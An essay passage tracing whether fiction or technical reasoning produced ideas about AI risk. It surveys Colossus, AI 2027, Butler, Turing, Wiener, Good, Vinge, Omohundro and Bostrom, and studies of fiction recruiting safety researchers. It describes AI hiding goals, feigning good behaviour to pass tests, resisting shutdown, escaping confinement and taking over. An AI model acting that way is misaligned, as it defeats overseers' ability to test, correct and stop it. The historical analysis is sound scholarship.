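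The early handover also explains why Colossus is so frank. It tells people what it wants and what will happen if they refuse. A machine that people could still switch off would have good reason to keep quiet until they couldn't, but Colossus is safe from the start, so it risks nothing by being honest. It hides something only once, over the triggers, when people are in a position to hurt it. Jones and Sargent were consistent here, but a viewer could come away expecting a dangerous AI to announce its intentions.

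The film gives little explanation for Colossus's growth in ability. Sci-fi Interfaces complains that characters talk about the machine's intelligence but the film hardly demonstrates it. In one early example, Colossus switches to a backup system after a power failure, which requires no intelligence. A few hours after it is linked to Guardian, Forbin reads a new statement about gravitation and announces that science has advanced by centuries. In Good's intelligence explosion, ability grows because each machine designs a better one, but Colossus orders a better machine only near the end, when it has already surpassed everyone. Talking to Guardian might give it new data, but that doesn't account for centuries of progress in physics. Forbin can only suggest that his team built Colossus better than they thought.

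Programmers write Colossus rather than train it, and it pursues the purpose they gave it. Developers today shape a system's behaviour largely through training, which can produce a goal that nobody wrote down, as happened with the agent that went to where the coin used to be. So *Colossus* deals with only one kind of misalignment, in which people get what they asked for and regret it. No one in the story wonders what the machine's goal really is, or tests the machine on something less important than the nuclear arsenal.

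### A scenario from 2025

The narrative forecast *AI 2027* (April 2025) fills in several of these gaps. In the worse of its two endings, an American company's AI comes out of training with goals that nobody chose, hides them, and designs a successor that will serve them. The successor is so useful that the company and then the government trust it with more and more. It secretly makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart while officials believe that the machines are helping to secure peace. Once robots can do the work that people did, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

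In *AI 2027*, as in Jones's novel, two rival machines join forces against their owners. Most of the other events happen in the opposite order. People hand over power late, after they have come to trust the machine, so nobody has to make one absurd decision at the beginning. The machine has to deceive them because for a long time they could still stop it. It also has robots, so it doesn't have to rely on resentful technicians. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, people hand over AI research, which looks much less alarming than handing over missiles.

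The newer scenario isn't necessarily more probable in every respect. It needs an AI that can deceive experts for months and an economy that robots can run, while Colossus needs only missiles and a government too afraid to resist. Its ending was also a choice, as Jones's was.

### What "plausible" can mean

A plot with this many steps is almost certain not to happen exactly as written. Even if each of eight steps had an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance of all eight would be about 17% (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). But concern about AI doesn't depend on details like the mistress or the oil complex, so it is fairer to divide the story into two parts. Let *q* be the chance that both governments, to prevent war, put their missiles under machines they can't switch off. Let *r* be the chance that, if they do, the machines take over in some way. The probability of a takeover by this route is *q*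 × *r*.

Reviewers who find the film believable are mostly talking about *r*, while those who find it silly are talking about *q*, so both can be right. If *r* is one half and *q* is one in a hundred, the chance of the takeover is one in two hundred. Even a flawless script, with *r* = 1, would only raise that to one in a hundred. *Colossus* works well as a study of what a powerful machine with a badly chosen goal might do, but as a forecast it depends on a decision that most viewers rightly think a government would avoid.

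But people make that decision, so *q* can be better estimated by looking at how armed forces actually divide authority between officers and machines, and how often organisations keep a working alternative to the software they rely on. Governments might also lose the ability to switch a machine off without ever deciding to, and without the mountain and belt of radiation that stop Forbin from shutting down Colossus. If hospitals, banks and air defences all came to depend on one system, an official who could legally shut it down might find that doing so would kill more people than leaving it on.

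## Whether the main ideas came from fiction or from technical reasoning

The fear of depending on machines too much to switch them off is older than computers. On 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published a letter titled "Darwin Among the Machines". Samuel Butler, then a local sheep farmer, wrote it under the pen name "Cellarius". He urged people to destroy every machine at once, and argued that objecting that this was impossible only proved that people were already slaves to their machines.

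Butler first made this argument in a newspaper, half-jokingly applying Darwin's theory to steam engines. He later built part of a novel around it, so defenders of science fiction can cite him. Several other ideas about AI risk have equally mixed origins, so finding the earliest date isn't enough. For fiction to have contributed an idea, somebody who worked on the problem must have learned it there.

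### Thirteen firsts

Luke Muehlhauser, then running the Singularity Institute, compiled a timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). It has 13 dated entries, starting with Butler's letter and ending in 1993. Four credit fiction: Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* for the extermination of humanity by robots, "With Folded Hands" for perverse instantiation, *Colossus* for the arms race, and Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* for the stealthy takeover of a computer network. *Colossus* shares its entry with a work of nonfiction. Butler's letter would be a fifth if satire counts as fiction. The other eight entries credit people writing as scientists or scholars, and three of those credit only I. J. Good.

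A reader suggested adding *The Terminator*. When Muehlhauser asked what new idea it had contributed, the reader conceded that it had probably only brought old ideas to a wider public. Another reader complained that a list without sceptics was cherry-picked. Leaving sceptics out doesn't affect who came first, but it means the timeline can't show how seriously people took these ideas when they appeared.

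Dates alone don't establish how a story and a later paper are related. The paper's writer may say that she took the idea from the story, in which case the influence is documented. She may have other grounds for the idea and use the story only as an illustration, so that her argument would still hold without it. Two people may also have had the same idea independently, but establishing this takes some evidence that neither knew of the other's work, such as publication in the same year. Often, a later reader notices a resemblance between a novel and a paper, but nothing shows whether they are connected.

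### Butler's tame humans

In his letter to The Press, Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that had followed plants and animals. He argued that people played the role of natural selection by keeping and improving the machines that served them best. He also thought machines were gaining power over people, even without any desires of their own, because more people spent their lives tending them every day.

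Butler expected machines to keep people as people keep horses and dogs, and to treat them kindly because the machines would need people to build and repair them. He also expected the machines to be better than people, with no greed, jealousy or ambition. Muehlhauser lists Butler's letter as a warning of existential risk. That is right if existential risk includes a permanent loss of control, but Butler said that humanity would survive.

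In Čapek's 1920 play, robots kill everyone except one man. Like Butler's machines, they turn out to need people to reproduce, because a character has burned the only instructions for making them. So Čapek saw the same dependence but didn't expect it to protect anyone. Scientists who warned of a takeover in the following decades tended to cite Butler, though. They got the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour, from Čapek's play, but it is harder to show that they got an argument from it.

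In a preface to *Erewhon*, his 1872 novel, Butler recalls rewriting the letter for a London paper in 1865, under the title "The Mechanical Creation", and then enlarging it again. Even in the finished novel, the argument appears as a treatise that the narrator has translated. Butler had started from Darwin's theory and written the argument as satire nine years before he made it part of a novel, which then reached a scientist.

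### Whether Turing was joking

That scientist was Alan Turing. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, he predicted that machines would take control in the way Butler describes. There is good evidence that Butler influenced him. Turing had already listed the machine chapters of *Erewhon* in the references of his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. His mother remembered that he was especially fond of the novel in his late teens, and thought it might have set him thinking about building an intelligent machine.

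But Turing kept Butler's ending and gave different reasons for it. Butler's machines evolve over ages and eventually die like other creatures, while Turing expected that machines would never die and would quickly overtake people.

Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant his predictions of a machine takeover. The philosopher Jack Copeland dismissed them as "comic-strip stuff", and Diane Proudfoot read them as gentle mockery of people who panic about machines, though with a serious edge. Turing was, after all, citing a satire, and he also teased intellectuals who feared for their jobs, telling them they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

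His other BBC talk of that year makes it hard to treat the prediction as only a joke. He said there that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years, and that it was "remote but not astronomically remote". He thought people would feel humbled even if they could switch off the power at strategic moments. A friend recalled that he often mixed jokes with earnestness, so his joking doesn't show that he didn't believe the prediction.

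So Turing probably meant the prediction and enjoyed annoying people with it, but he may not have meant it as a warning. He talked about humiliation more than harm, and he may have thought some of his listeners deserved to be humbled. Defenders who cite him as an early prophet of catastrophe are reading some of the alarm into his words.

### Wishes and bottles

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was certainly giving a warning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he complained that people dismissed Butler's prediction because they believed a machine could produce only what its makers had put into it. His counterexample was IBM's draughts-playing program, which after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training could beat the man who had programmed it.

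A learning machine works so much faster than people that it may have finished acting long before anyone understands why it acted as it did. Wiener applied this to nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably be gone before the machine had enough examples, so it would have to learn from war games. If the scoring rules of the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that won on points but destroyed the country.

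Wiener turned to stories only after this. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy sets a broom to carrying water and can't stop it, but his master returns in time. Wiener changed that ending to fit his argument, suggesting that if the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

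Wiener borrowed these tales to illustrate a point he also made without magic. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener introduces all the tales as cases of literal-minded magic, but the one from the *Arabian Nights* doesn't fit, because the genie in his version is simply malicious and has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him.

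Storytellers knew long before Wiener that a wish granted literally can ruin the person who makes it, and he may have learned this from them as a child. He added that, with machines, the danger depends on speed. A slow, literal-minded servant is only a nuisance, because his employer can correct him. But if a machine is too fast to stop, Wiener wrote, people had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

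Such comparisons were easy to find. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, compared the computer to the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science fiction magazines for readers of *Fortune*. The tales were easier to remember than Wiener's reasoning. Decades later, someone posted *Norbert Wiener's Paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* on the forum LessWrong and reported surprise at how closely the paper overlapped with the forum's own discussions of AI risk. If people who worry about AI can be surprised to find their ideas in a paper in *Science*, a resemblance between a paper and an old novel is weak evidence that anyone had read the novel.

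### From automata to the explosion

In lectures in 1948 and 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann asked what happens when machines build other machines. He thought that simple machines could only produce simpler ones, but that above some level of complexity, machines could produce others more complex than themselves, and the process could become "explosive". As a simplified illustration, if each machine builds a successor 0.9 times as complex as itself, about 35% of the original complexity remains after ten generations, whereas a factor of 1.1 increases it to about 2.6 times the original. Von Neumann was describing complexity in general and did not mention intelligence or danger in these passages.

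In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) applied similar reasoning to intelligence and expected an intelligence explosion to end in either a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He wrote that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, explained how someone might build a highly intelligent machine. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about the last million involved human forms, so he thought the hard part was building a machine with the potential intelligence of a small lizard. A much more expensive machine could then match a baby, and a slightly more expensive one could match a baby Newton. Its makers would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a bigger and cheaper machine. He guessed that this would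 happen in 1978. If machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, he put his hope in specially bred human geniuses.

The general idea probably appeared in fiction first. John W. Campbell's story "The Last Evolution", in which machines design their own successors, was published in 1932, though Muehlhauser lists it only as further reading. But Good published the idea before he made his remark about science fiction, and in his 1962 notes he traced it to something he had written in a statistics journal in 1951.

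In 1962 Good worried that a selfish machine might not want to design a better one to replace it, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. A few years later he mentioned a science fiction story about a machine that refuses to design its successor. He may have got the worry from that story, or he may have thought of it himself and found the story afterwards.

### Two superpowers and one machine

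Muehlhauser describes *Colossus* as the story of an arms race in which one of the two computers improves itself enough to take over the planet. The novel doesn't quite match this description, because the two governments aren't knowingly racing and the machines take over together.

The nonfiction work that shares the entry is a better fit. In 1966 the British writer C. Maxwell Cade described a dilemma for any government with a superhuman machine. If the government limits what the machine may know, it gets bad advice, but if it doesn't, the machine in effect makes the decisions. A country that followed such a machine would soon dominate the others, so they would have to hand control to machines too or submit. Cade expected this to end in a dictatorship over the whole Earth.

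Cade's argument gives a reason for the step in *Colossus* that viewers find hardest to believe, in which a government gives up control. It assumes that a government can't take good advice without losing the power to reject it. A chess player who consults a computer can still choose his own moves, but if he loses whenever he ignores its advice, he will soon be following it. Books take time to write and publish, so Jones and Cade probably didn't get the idea from each other. The only connection may be that both were writing in Britain during the Cold War.

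The idea that the two machines would merge appeared four years before Jones used it. In 1962 the mathematician Good suggested that if America and Russia built the first two intelligent machines, the machines could hold a summit conference by satellite and decide to become one. Jones made the merger frightening, but Good recommended it as "a possible route to world government" and wanted the United Nations to control the result. Nothing shows that Jones had read Good.

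### A program that plays dead

In 1971 an engineer, Bob Thomas, wrote Creeper, a program that moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Muehlhauser credits John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* with the idea of the computer worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine, but the novel came out four years after Creeper, in 1975. Engineers took mostly the name from Brunner, whose characters use a "tapeworm". John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox acknowledged him when they described their own worm programs in 1982.

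Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) is the best evidence that the main ideas appeared first in fiction, because it combines more of the modern worries than any other work on the timeline. By Muehlhauser's account, Ryan's program at first only learns to break into computers and copy itself. It then finds ways to make itself more intelligent, tries to protect itself and gather resources, and fakes its own death to grow in secret before it turns on people.

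Nick Bostrom named this last manoeuvre the "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Muehlhauser gives no sign that Bostrom got the idea from Ryan. Bostrom also drew a conclusion that the plot doesn't require: a weak AI with bad goals has good reason to behave well until it is strong, so people can learn very little from its good behaviour.

Suppose inspectors think there is a 10% chance that an AI is hostile, and a friendly AI passes their test 95% of the time. If a hostile AI is careless and passes only half the time, a pass lowers that 10% to about 5.5%. If a hostile AI knows what the inspectors want and also passes 95% of the time, the chance stays at 10%, however many such tests they add. A reader of Ryan's novel learns that one program hid. She could work out from this that testing in general has a problem, but the novel doesn't make that argument.

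### What Omohundro and Bostrom added

In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro derived self-preservation from the economists' idea of a rational agent, which chooses whatever action it expects to serve its goal best. His reasoning did not rely on a story about an attack. He argued that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off and try to acquire more resources, unless its designers took special care to prevent this.

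Let *s* be the chance that the robot achieves its goal if it stays on, *t* the chance that someone or something achieves it anyway if the robot is off, and *c* the amount by which resisting shutdown lowers its chance of success. The robot has a reason to resist if

*s* − *c* > *t*.

The inequality holds for any goal, not just chess, that the robot is much more likely to achieve by staying on, as long as the downsides of resisting are small enough. A similar argument applies to changes of goal. If someone offers to reprogram the robot to prefer draughts, it judges the offer by its current preference for chess, so it sees a future spent on draughts as a waste.

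Bostrom generalised this in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) with two claims, instrumental convergence and what he called the orthogonality thesis. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. It contradicts Butler, who had assumed that machines more powerful than people would also be better in character. Good had implicitly rejected that assumption in 1959, since machines would not need to be given the aim of serving people if they were bound to acquire it.

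HAL, Colossus and P-1 all protect themselves because their authors needed them to. Omohundro and Bostrom gave reasons to expect self-protection from machines with many different goals, and critics can challenge those reasons one at a time, as Dmitri Gallow has. Engineers can also use the reasons in design, whereas someone who has only seen *2001* knows that HAL should have been built differently but not how. The inequality fails if *t* is as large as *s*, for example because people will finish the work after switching the robot off, or if *c* is very large. A designer can try to bring about either condition.

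Nonfiction writers didn't always argue in this way. In 1970 Good explained why being ready to switch off a machine might not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, preferring older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", then imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the motivation of machines, as they do with politicians, but he reached that conclusion through a story that would have fit in Jones's fiction.

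### Vinge and others who did both

Vernor Vinge worked in the mathematics department at San Diego State University and had written science fiction since the 1960s. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, he argued that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine. He was arguing against the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine such machines and still use their results.

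Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Within a few years, he argued, the prisoner would think of some "helpful advice" that incidentally set him free. Ten years of the prisoner's planning would seem to the masters like a little over five minutes. Vinge considered a mind that is only faster than a human's to be the weak kind of superhuman intelligence. A dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never have a human insight, and a strongly superhuman mind would differ from a human one by more than speed.

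Ten of the 32 items in Vinge's list of sources are fiction, including two of his own stories. But his argument about confinement depends on the difference in speed between machines and people, not on the fiction. Wiener had based his warning on the same difference, though Vinge doesn't cite him. Vinge uses Asimov's laws as an example of built-in rules, but objects that rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable, so competitors would build machines without them.

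Vinge also uses *Dune* as an example, because it has a law against thinking machines. He thought such a law would only ensure that someone else got them first. Sci Phi Journal traces the name of the revolt behind Herbert's ban, the Butlerian Jihad, to Samuel Butler, who wrote *Erewhon*. Butler's proposal to destroy the machines thus reached a NASA symposium 130 years later, as an example of something that wouldn't work.

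In one passage Vinge comes close to saying that writing fiction was itself a method of discovery. He suggests that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, were perhaps the first to feel the effect of superhuman machines. When they tried to extrapolate carefully, they ran into what he calls "an opaque wall across the future", beyond which they could no longer set a believable story. They found this limit by trying to write the stories, though a novelist may also get stuck because he has run out of ideas, as Vinge half admits. In a 1974 article on "the ignorance explosion", Julius Lukasiewicz similarly doubted that a merely intelligent person could predict what an ultraintelligent machine would do.

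Other scientists also wrote fiction. Vinge cites *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966), which the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén, a future Nobel laureate, published under a pseudonym. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, by contrast, put many of his ideas about machine intelligence into a long essay, *Summa Technologiae* (1964). According to *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, it received little attention, and a full English translation came out only in 2014. Lem isn't on Muehlhauser's timeline. He was early, but few later English-speaking theorists could have read the essay.

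Researchers also advised filmmakers, which makes the direction of influence even harder to trace. Good advised Kubrick, so a young programmer who got an idea from HAL may have been getting it indirectly from Good. Marvin Minsky, who also advised Kubrick, later wrote an afterword for Vinge's story "True Names".

### Who owed what to whom

| Idea | Earlier work | Later work | Relation | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
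| Machines take control from people | Butler, 1863 and 1872 | Turing, 1951; Wiener, 1960 | Documented debt | Both name Butler |
| Robots exterminate people | Čapek, 1920 | Good, 1959 | Resemblance seen afterwards | Nothing connects the passage to the play |
| Wishes granted to the letter | "The Monkey's Paw" and older tales | Wiener, 1960 | Borrowed illustration | The bottle factory makes the same point |
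| Perverse instantiation by robots | Williamson, 1947 | Bostrom, 2014 | Resemblance seen afterwards | Muehlhauser matched them |
| Intelligence explosion | Campbell, 1932 | Good, 1959 | Probably independent invention | Good traced the idea to his own earlier work |
| Rivalry forces states to hand over control | Jones, 1966 | Cade, 1966 | Probably independent invention | Same year |
| American and Russian machines merge | Good, 1962 | Jones, 1966 | Resemblance seen afterwards | No sign that Jones had read Good |
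| Self-spreading program | Brunner, 1975 | Shoch and Hupp, 1982 | Documented debt, for the name | They credit Brunner, but Creeper came first |
| Self-preservation and feigned death | Ryan, 1977 | Omohundro, 2008; Bostrom, 2014 | Resemblance seen afterwards | Omohundro argued from economics |
| Ban on thinking machines | *Dune*, 1965 | Vinge, 1993 | Borrowed illustration | He cites it as a policy that would fail |
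| A clever machine defeats its guards | Good, 1970 | Vinge, 1993 | Resemblance seen afterwards | He cites other work by Good |

Such a table probably undercounts fiction's influence, because authors choose which influences to admit. Turing and Wiener could name Butler without embarrassment because he was a dead Victorian with a literary reputation. A scientist who had found the same idea in a pulp magazine had less reason to mention it. The Singularity Institute told readers that it was interested in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling", but a group that wants engineers to take it seriously has an obvious motive to write that, whether or not fiction influenced its members.

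Even when a writer is known to have drawn on fiction, the fiction may have made little difference. Turing had his own reasons to expect machines to overtake people, and might have made the same prediction if Butler had never written about machines. Cade would presumably have published his dilemma without Jones's novel. When readers asked Muehlhauser what use the history was, he answered in part that it could show how often people reach these conclusions independently. The more often they do, the less any single story can have sped up the theory's development, though it may still have drawn in someone who would otherwise have worked on something else.

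## Whether stories brought people into AI safety

A novel that added nothing to the theory of AI risk could still have mattered by persuading the right person to work on the problem. Defenders of science fiction often say this happened, but they rely mostly on anecdotes. The 2018 dissertation *Investigating the Intersection of Science Fiction, Human-Computer Interaction and Computer Science Research* reports that there are few studies of how computer scientists use science fiction, and that these depend mostly on scattered oral accounts.

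### What twenty AI researchers read

The best study so far is *What AI researchers read* (2022), by Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard and Sarah Dillon, the literary scholar who co-wrote *Storylistening*. They interviewed twenty AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading and combined the answers with existing evidence. They found that literature played a part in six areas: research focus, career choice, community formation, science communication, ethical thinking, and imagining the societies that AI might bring about.

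Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch)*, writes that literature encourages some people to enter the field. Her example from the interviews is a researcher who named Isaac Asimov's robot stories as a key reason for wanting to become an expert in cognitive robotics, "the real Susan Calvin". Calvin, Asimov's robot psychologist, spends much of her time working out why robots misbehave, so this ambition isn't far from AI safety. But a reader could want to work with robots without ever worrying about them.

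The other five roles mostly concern people who are already in the field. One interviewee's team read William Gibson's *Neuromancer* when it came out, and it made them want a cooler interface, though it didn't give them their research ideas. Another interviewee, who works on computers that respond to emotion, said Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of how people behave. Several talked about films such as *The Terminator* because the films came up when they explained their work to the public, sometimes only to say that their work was nothing like them.

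Dillon's account of community formation makes it hard to assume that science fiction drew its readers into AI. A major British AI research centre named two of its communal areas after Asimov and the novelist Iain M. Banks, and one researcher took this as a sign that she ought to read them, so in her case working in AI led to the science fiction. A newcomer who has never read Banks may feel like an outsider. Dillon also worries that this shared reading keeps some people out, because the stories that came up most in the interviews seem to be largely by white Anglo-American men.

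Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard call their study a pilot, and Dillon wants larger studies to test its categories. Even if they had picked their twenty researchers at random, and five had credited a novel with their choice of career, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. They also asked about reading, which prompted the researchers to talk about it. If they had asked the same people about their maths teachers, they would probably have heard about inspiring maths teachers. They studied AI researchers in general, most of whom don't work on safety.

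### Yudkowsky's library book

The best-known person in AI safety to credit science fiction is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later warned against reasoning from it. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message he posted online in his late teens, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled that he happened to borrow Vernor Vinge's *True Names* from a library. In it he read that once people create minds greater than their own, history will reach a "singularity", beyond which nobody can extrapolate. He thought that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

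It would be hard to find a clearer account of a book changing someone's career, and Yudkowsky wrote it only a few years afterwards. But the sentence that changed his career is a general claim about the future, of the kind Vinge also made in his 1993 paper, with no characters or events in it. Yudkowsky was also an unusually receptive reader. He had grown up with *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a nonfiction book by Ed Regis, and already wanted to upload his mind, build his own planet and live more or less for ever. He might well have come across Vinge's idea elsewhere a year or two later.

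The book also led him to the wrong side, from the point of view of AI safety. At first he was sure that the superhuman minds, which he called "the Powers", would be ethical and would upgrade him into one of them, and he spent much of his time urging people to get to the singularity. By September 1998 he accepted that the Powers might take people apart for their atoms merely because it was efficient, even if humans posed no threat, though he still expected them to be ethical. This is very close to the modern argument about indifference. Yet he concluded that the singularity was still "the only sane way to go", since every generation dies anyway and humanity might die giving birth to something greater.

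So Yudkowsky had understood the danger and still wanted to hasten it. The Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), which he helped to found, began with the aim of building a superhuman AI. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a hostile essay in the *New Statesman*, says that after this early excitement Yudkowsky came to think that AI might be malign but that people could align it with human values, and that he has more recently given up that hope. Vinge's book got him interested in superintelligence, but he didn't change his mind about what to do with it until years after reading the book.

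### Other people's books

Max Harms, the MIRI researcher who grew up reading *Dune*, gives a similar account. He says he became a transhumanist, someone who wants technology to take people beyond their biological limits, and now spends all day thinking about superintelligence. He told Rob Wiblin in an October 2025 interview that he had been in the field since about 2011, and he started his job at MIRI in 2017, according to MIRI's *Max Harms*. But Harms admits that an inborn disposition may explain both his love of *Dune* and his transhumanism. He also expects that for everyone who chose a career because of a story, several others in the field chose it for practical reasons, because of real events or by chance.

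Harms says several people in AI safety have told him that his novel *Crystal Society* alerted them to the danger. A reader who commented on his essay called the novel's trilogy a major reason for becoming concerned. The books had explained the distinction between a faster mind and a better one, which Vinge illustrated with his speeded-up dog. The reader then went on to Nick Bostrom's work. This is roughly what defenders hope for, because the reader learned something specific from a story and then looked for the argument behind it.

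*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Yudkowsky published online between 2010 and 2015, may have brought more people into AI safety than any other work of fiction. In his version, an Oxford professor has raised Harry, who studies magic scientifically. Harms names Neel Nanda, Alex Turner and Mihály Bárász among the AI researchers who joined the effort to reduce existential risk in large part because of the book. But it is a fantasy about how to think clearly, so reading it could not serve as a rehearsal for an AI takeover. Its readers presumably learned about the danger afterwards, from Yudkowsky's essays or from other fans. The book is good evidence that fiction can recruit people, but it gives little reason to think they need to read about dangerous machines first.

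*2001* and *I, Robot* have a better claim to have taught the danger itself. In *Meet the authors* (Zhao, Lu and Zeng, 2023), three members of a Beijing laboratory that works on brain-inspired and ethical AI explain how they came to the field. Enmeng Lu says that films about people and robots living in harmony made him want to bring that future about, while the scenes in *2001* and *I, Robot* where machines get out of control made him think about how to keep robots safe. He found real robotics quite different from the films. Yi Zeng, who runs the laboratory, now warns that misused or badly designed AI could be catastrophic, but the film he credits inspired him to build AI. He says a scene in Spielberg's *A.I.*, in which researchers discuss simulating the brain to make robots that can love, led him to realise as a student that he wanted to build them.

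Their colleague Yuxuan Zhao doesn't mention any fiction. He taught himself computer science while taking a degree in pharmaceutical engineering, and he credits his career to curiosity and to Zeng, who hired and guided him. If Zeng is right that a Spielberg film influenced his own path, the film also indirectly helped Zhao find a mentor and a place in the laboratory, though a survey would record Zhao as uninfluenced by stories.

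### How many came this way

Surveys give no reliable figure for the share of safety researchers who came through fiction. Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, surveyed about 200 people. Most were involved or interested in longtermist work, which aims to improve the very long-run future and includes much of AI safety. The survey included several questions about what had influenced their path into this work. But the foundation mostly invited people its staff or advisers already knew. Because it wanted the results to guide its grants, it was most interested in influences since mid-2017, although many respondents had been influenced earlier. Such a survey is not best suited to detecting the influence of a novel read at twelve. Even with a perfect survey, researchers would have to decide how to divide credit between a novel and the friend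 who lent it.

A commenter on Harms's essay gives a much rougher number, from a 2014 reunion of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking. Some attendees looked for questions that would split the group in half, and the first that did was whether people were there because of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Not everyone there worked on AI, and half is probably far above the figure for AI safety as a whole, because such a reunion attracts Yudkowsky's readers.

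There is better data on astronomers. For *Evidencing the interaction between science fiction enthusiasm and career aspirations*, Stanway (2022) put up a poster at the UK's National Astronomy Meeting and invited people to place a sticker on a chart to show how much they liked science fiction and how much it had influenced their career or life choices. Of the 239 people who did, 223 (93%) expressed an interest in science fiction and 164 (69%) said it had influenced them. The rest of the poster was about cosmic catastrophes in science fiction, which must have attracted fans. But 643 people attended the meeting in person, so even if science fiction had influenced none of the others, the share influenced would still be about 26%.

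Stanway also describes a survey by Lindy Orthia that started with the audience instead of the scientists. Its 575 respondents were interested in both science and *Doctor Who*, and more than two thirds had a science degree. Between 75% and 78% of those who answered a question about the programme's effect on their education or career said it had made no difference. The two surveys differ in several ways, but part of the gap between their results is to be expected. If a thousand children love a programme and ten of them become astronomers because of it, a survey of astronomers may find that it was very influential, while a survey of its fans will find that it affected very few of their careers.

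### Memory and missing people

People can accurately remember reading *I, Robot* and still be wrong about whether it led them into robotics. For *Science Fiction in the Lives of Scientists and Engineers*, Fleischmann and Templeton interviewed fourteen people at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and found ten groups of influences on their careers. Science fiction was one, and others included the space programme, the job market, family and luck. They warn that people often can't tell such influences apart. When Stanway polled her own department, some astronomers said they had loved science before they loved science fiction, and others said the Moon landings or television documentaries had influenced them more.

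People may also leave fiction out when they explain how they came to AI safety. Another of Harms's commenters thinks serious people would rather credit a scientific paper than a cartoon they saw as children. It is impossible to say whether this outweighs the temptation to overstate fiction's influence because it makes a good origin story.

People whom fiction put off are even harder to count, because they aren't in the field to answer the survey. Wiblin told Harms that some people had been sceptical of the whole subject because it sounded too much like science fiction, though he heard this less than he used to. Harms called this "a garbage argument". It is a bad one, but it can still send a talented student into other work. By contrast, six astronomers in Stanway's poster disliked science fiction but said it had influenced them strongly. She suggests that irritation with its mistakes may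 have led some of them to look into the real science.

The largest problem with the claim that stories brought people into AI safety is that so many technical people read science fiction. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* describes researchers in AI, robotics and information science as typically familiar with the genre. Even if 93% of safety researchers liked science fiction, that wouldn't show it led them to the field, because astronomers like it too and mostly haven't gone into AI safety.

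### A fairer comparison

A better study would compare safety researchers with people of the same age and training who work on other parts of machine learning. Both groups would get a list of titles and tick the ones they had read before they first heard a serious argument about AI risk. The list should include a few invented titles, to catch people who tick everything. Let *a* be the share of safety researchers who had read a story about dangerous AI by then, and *b* the share of the others. The comparison that matters is the ratio of the odds,

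[*a* / (1 − *a*)] ÷ [*b* / (1 − *b*)].

If both shares are 90%, the ratio is 1, and readers are no more likely than non-readers to be in the safety group. If *a* is 90% and *b* is 80%, the ratio is 2.25, so readers have more than twice the odds of being in that group. That still wouldn't rule out Harms's worry that the same disposition led people to both the books and the job.

Only random assignment would deal with that. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that randomly assigned AI experts one of four short readings. One was by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, on why AI might not do what people want, and another was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. All four were nonfiction, but researchers could use the same design to compare Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" with an essay that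 makes the same argument and a robot story in which nothing goes wrong. If Williamson's story had no more effect than the essay, any effect it had would come from its argument.

Changing someone's opinion for an afternoon is much easier than changing her career. Suppose that 1% of computer science students would go into AI safety anyway, and that a free novel raised this to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 2,300 students in each of two groups, and would have to wait years for the result. A charity with more requests for a novel than copies could give them out by lottery and follow up both winners and losers, perhaps checking first who signed up for a course on AI safety.

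The follow-up would have to record whether people went into AI and what they did there. A novel that led one reader into safety research and twenty into racing to build a more powerful system might do more harm than good. In 1998, for example, Yudkowsky would have truthfully told the researchers that a book had given him his life's work, which at that point was bringing about the singularity.

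## What films and novels did for nuclear and computer security

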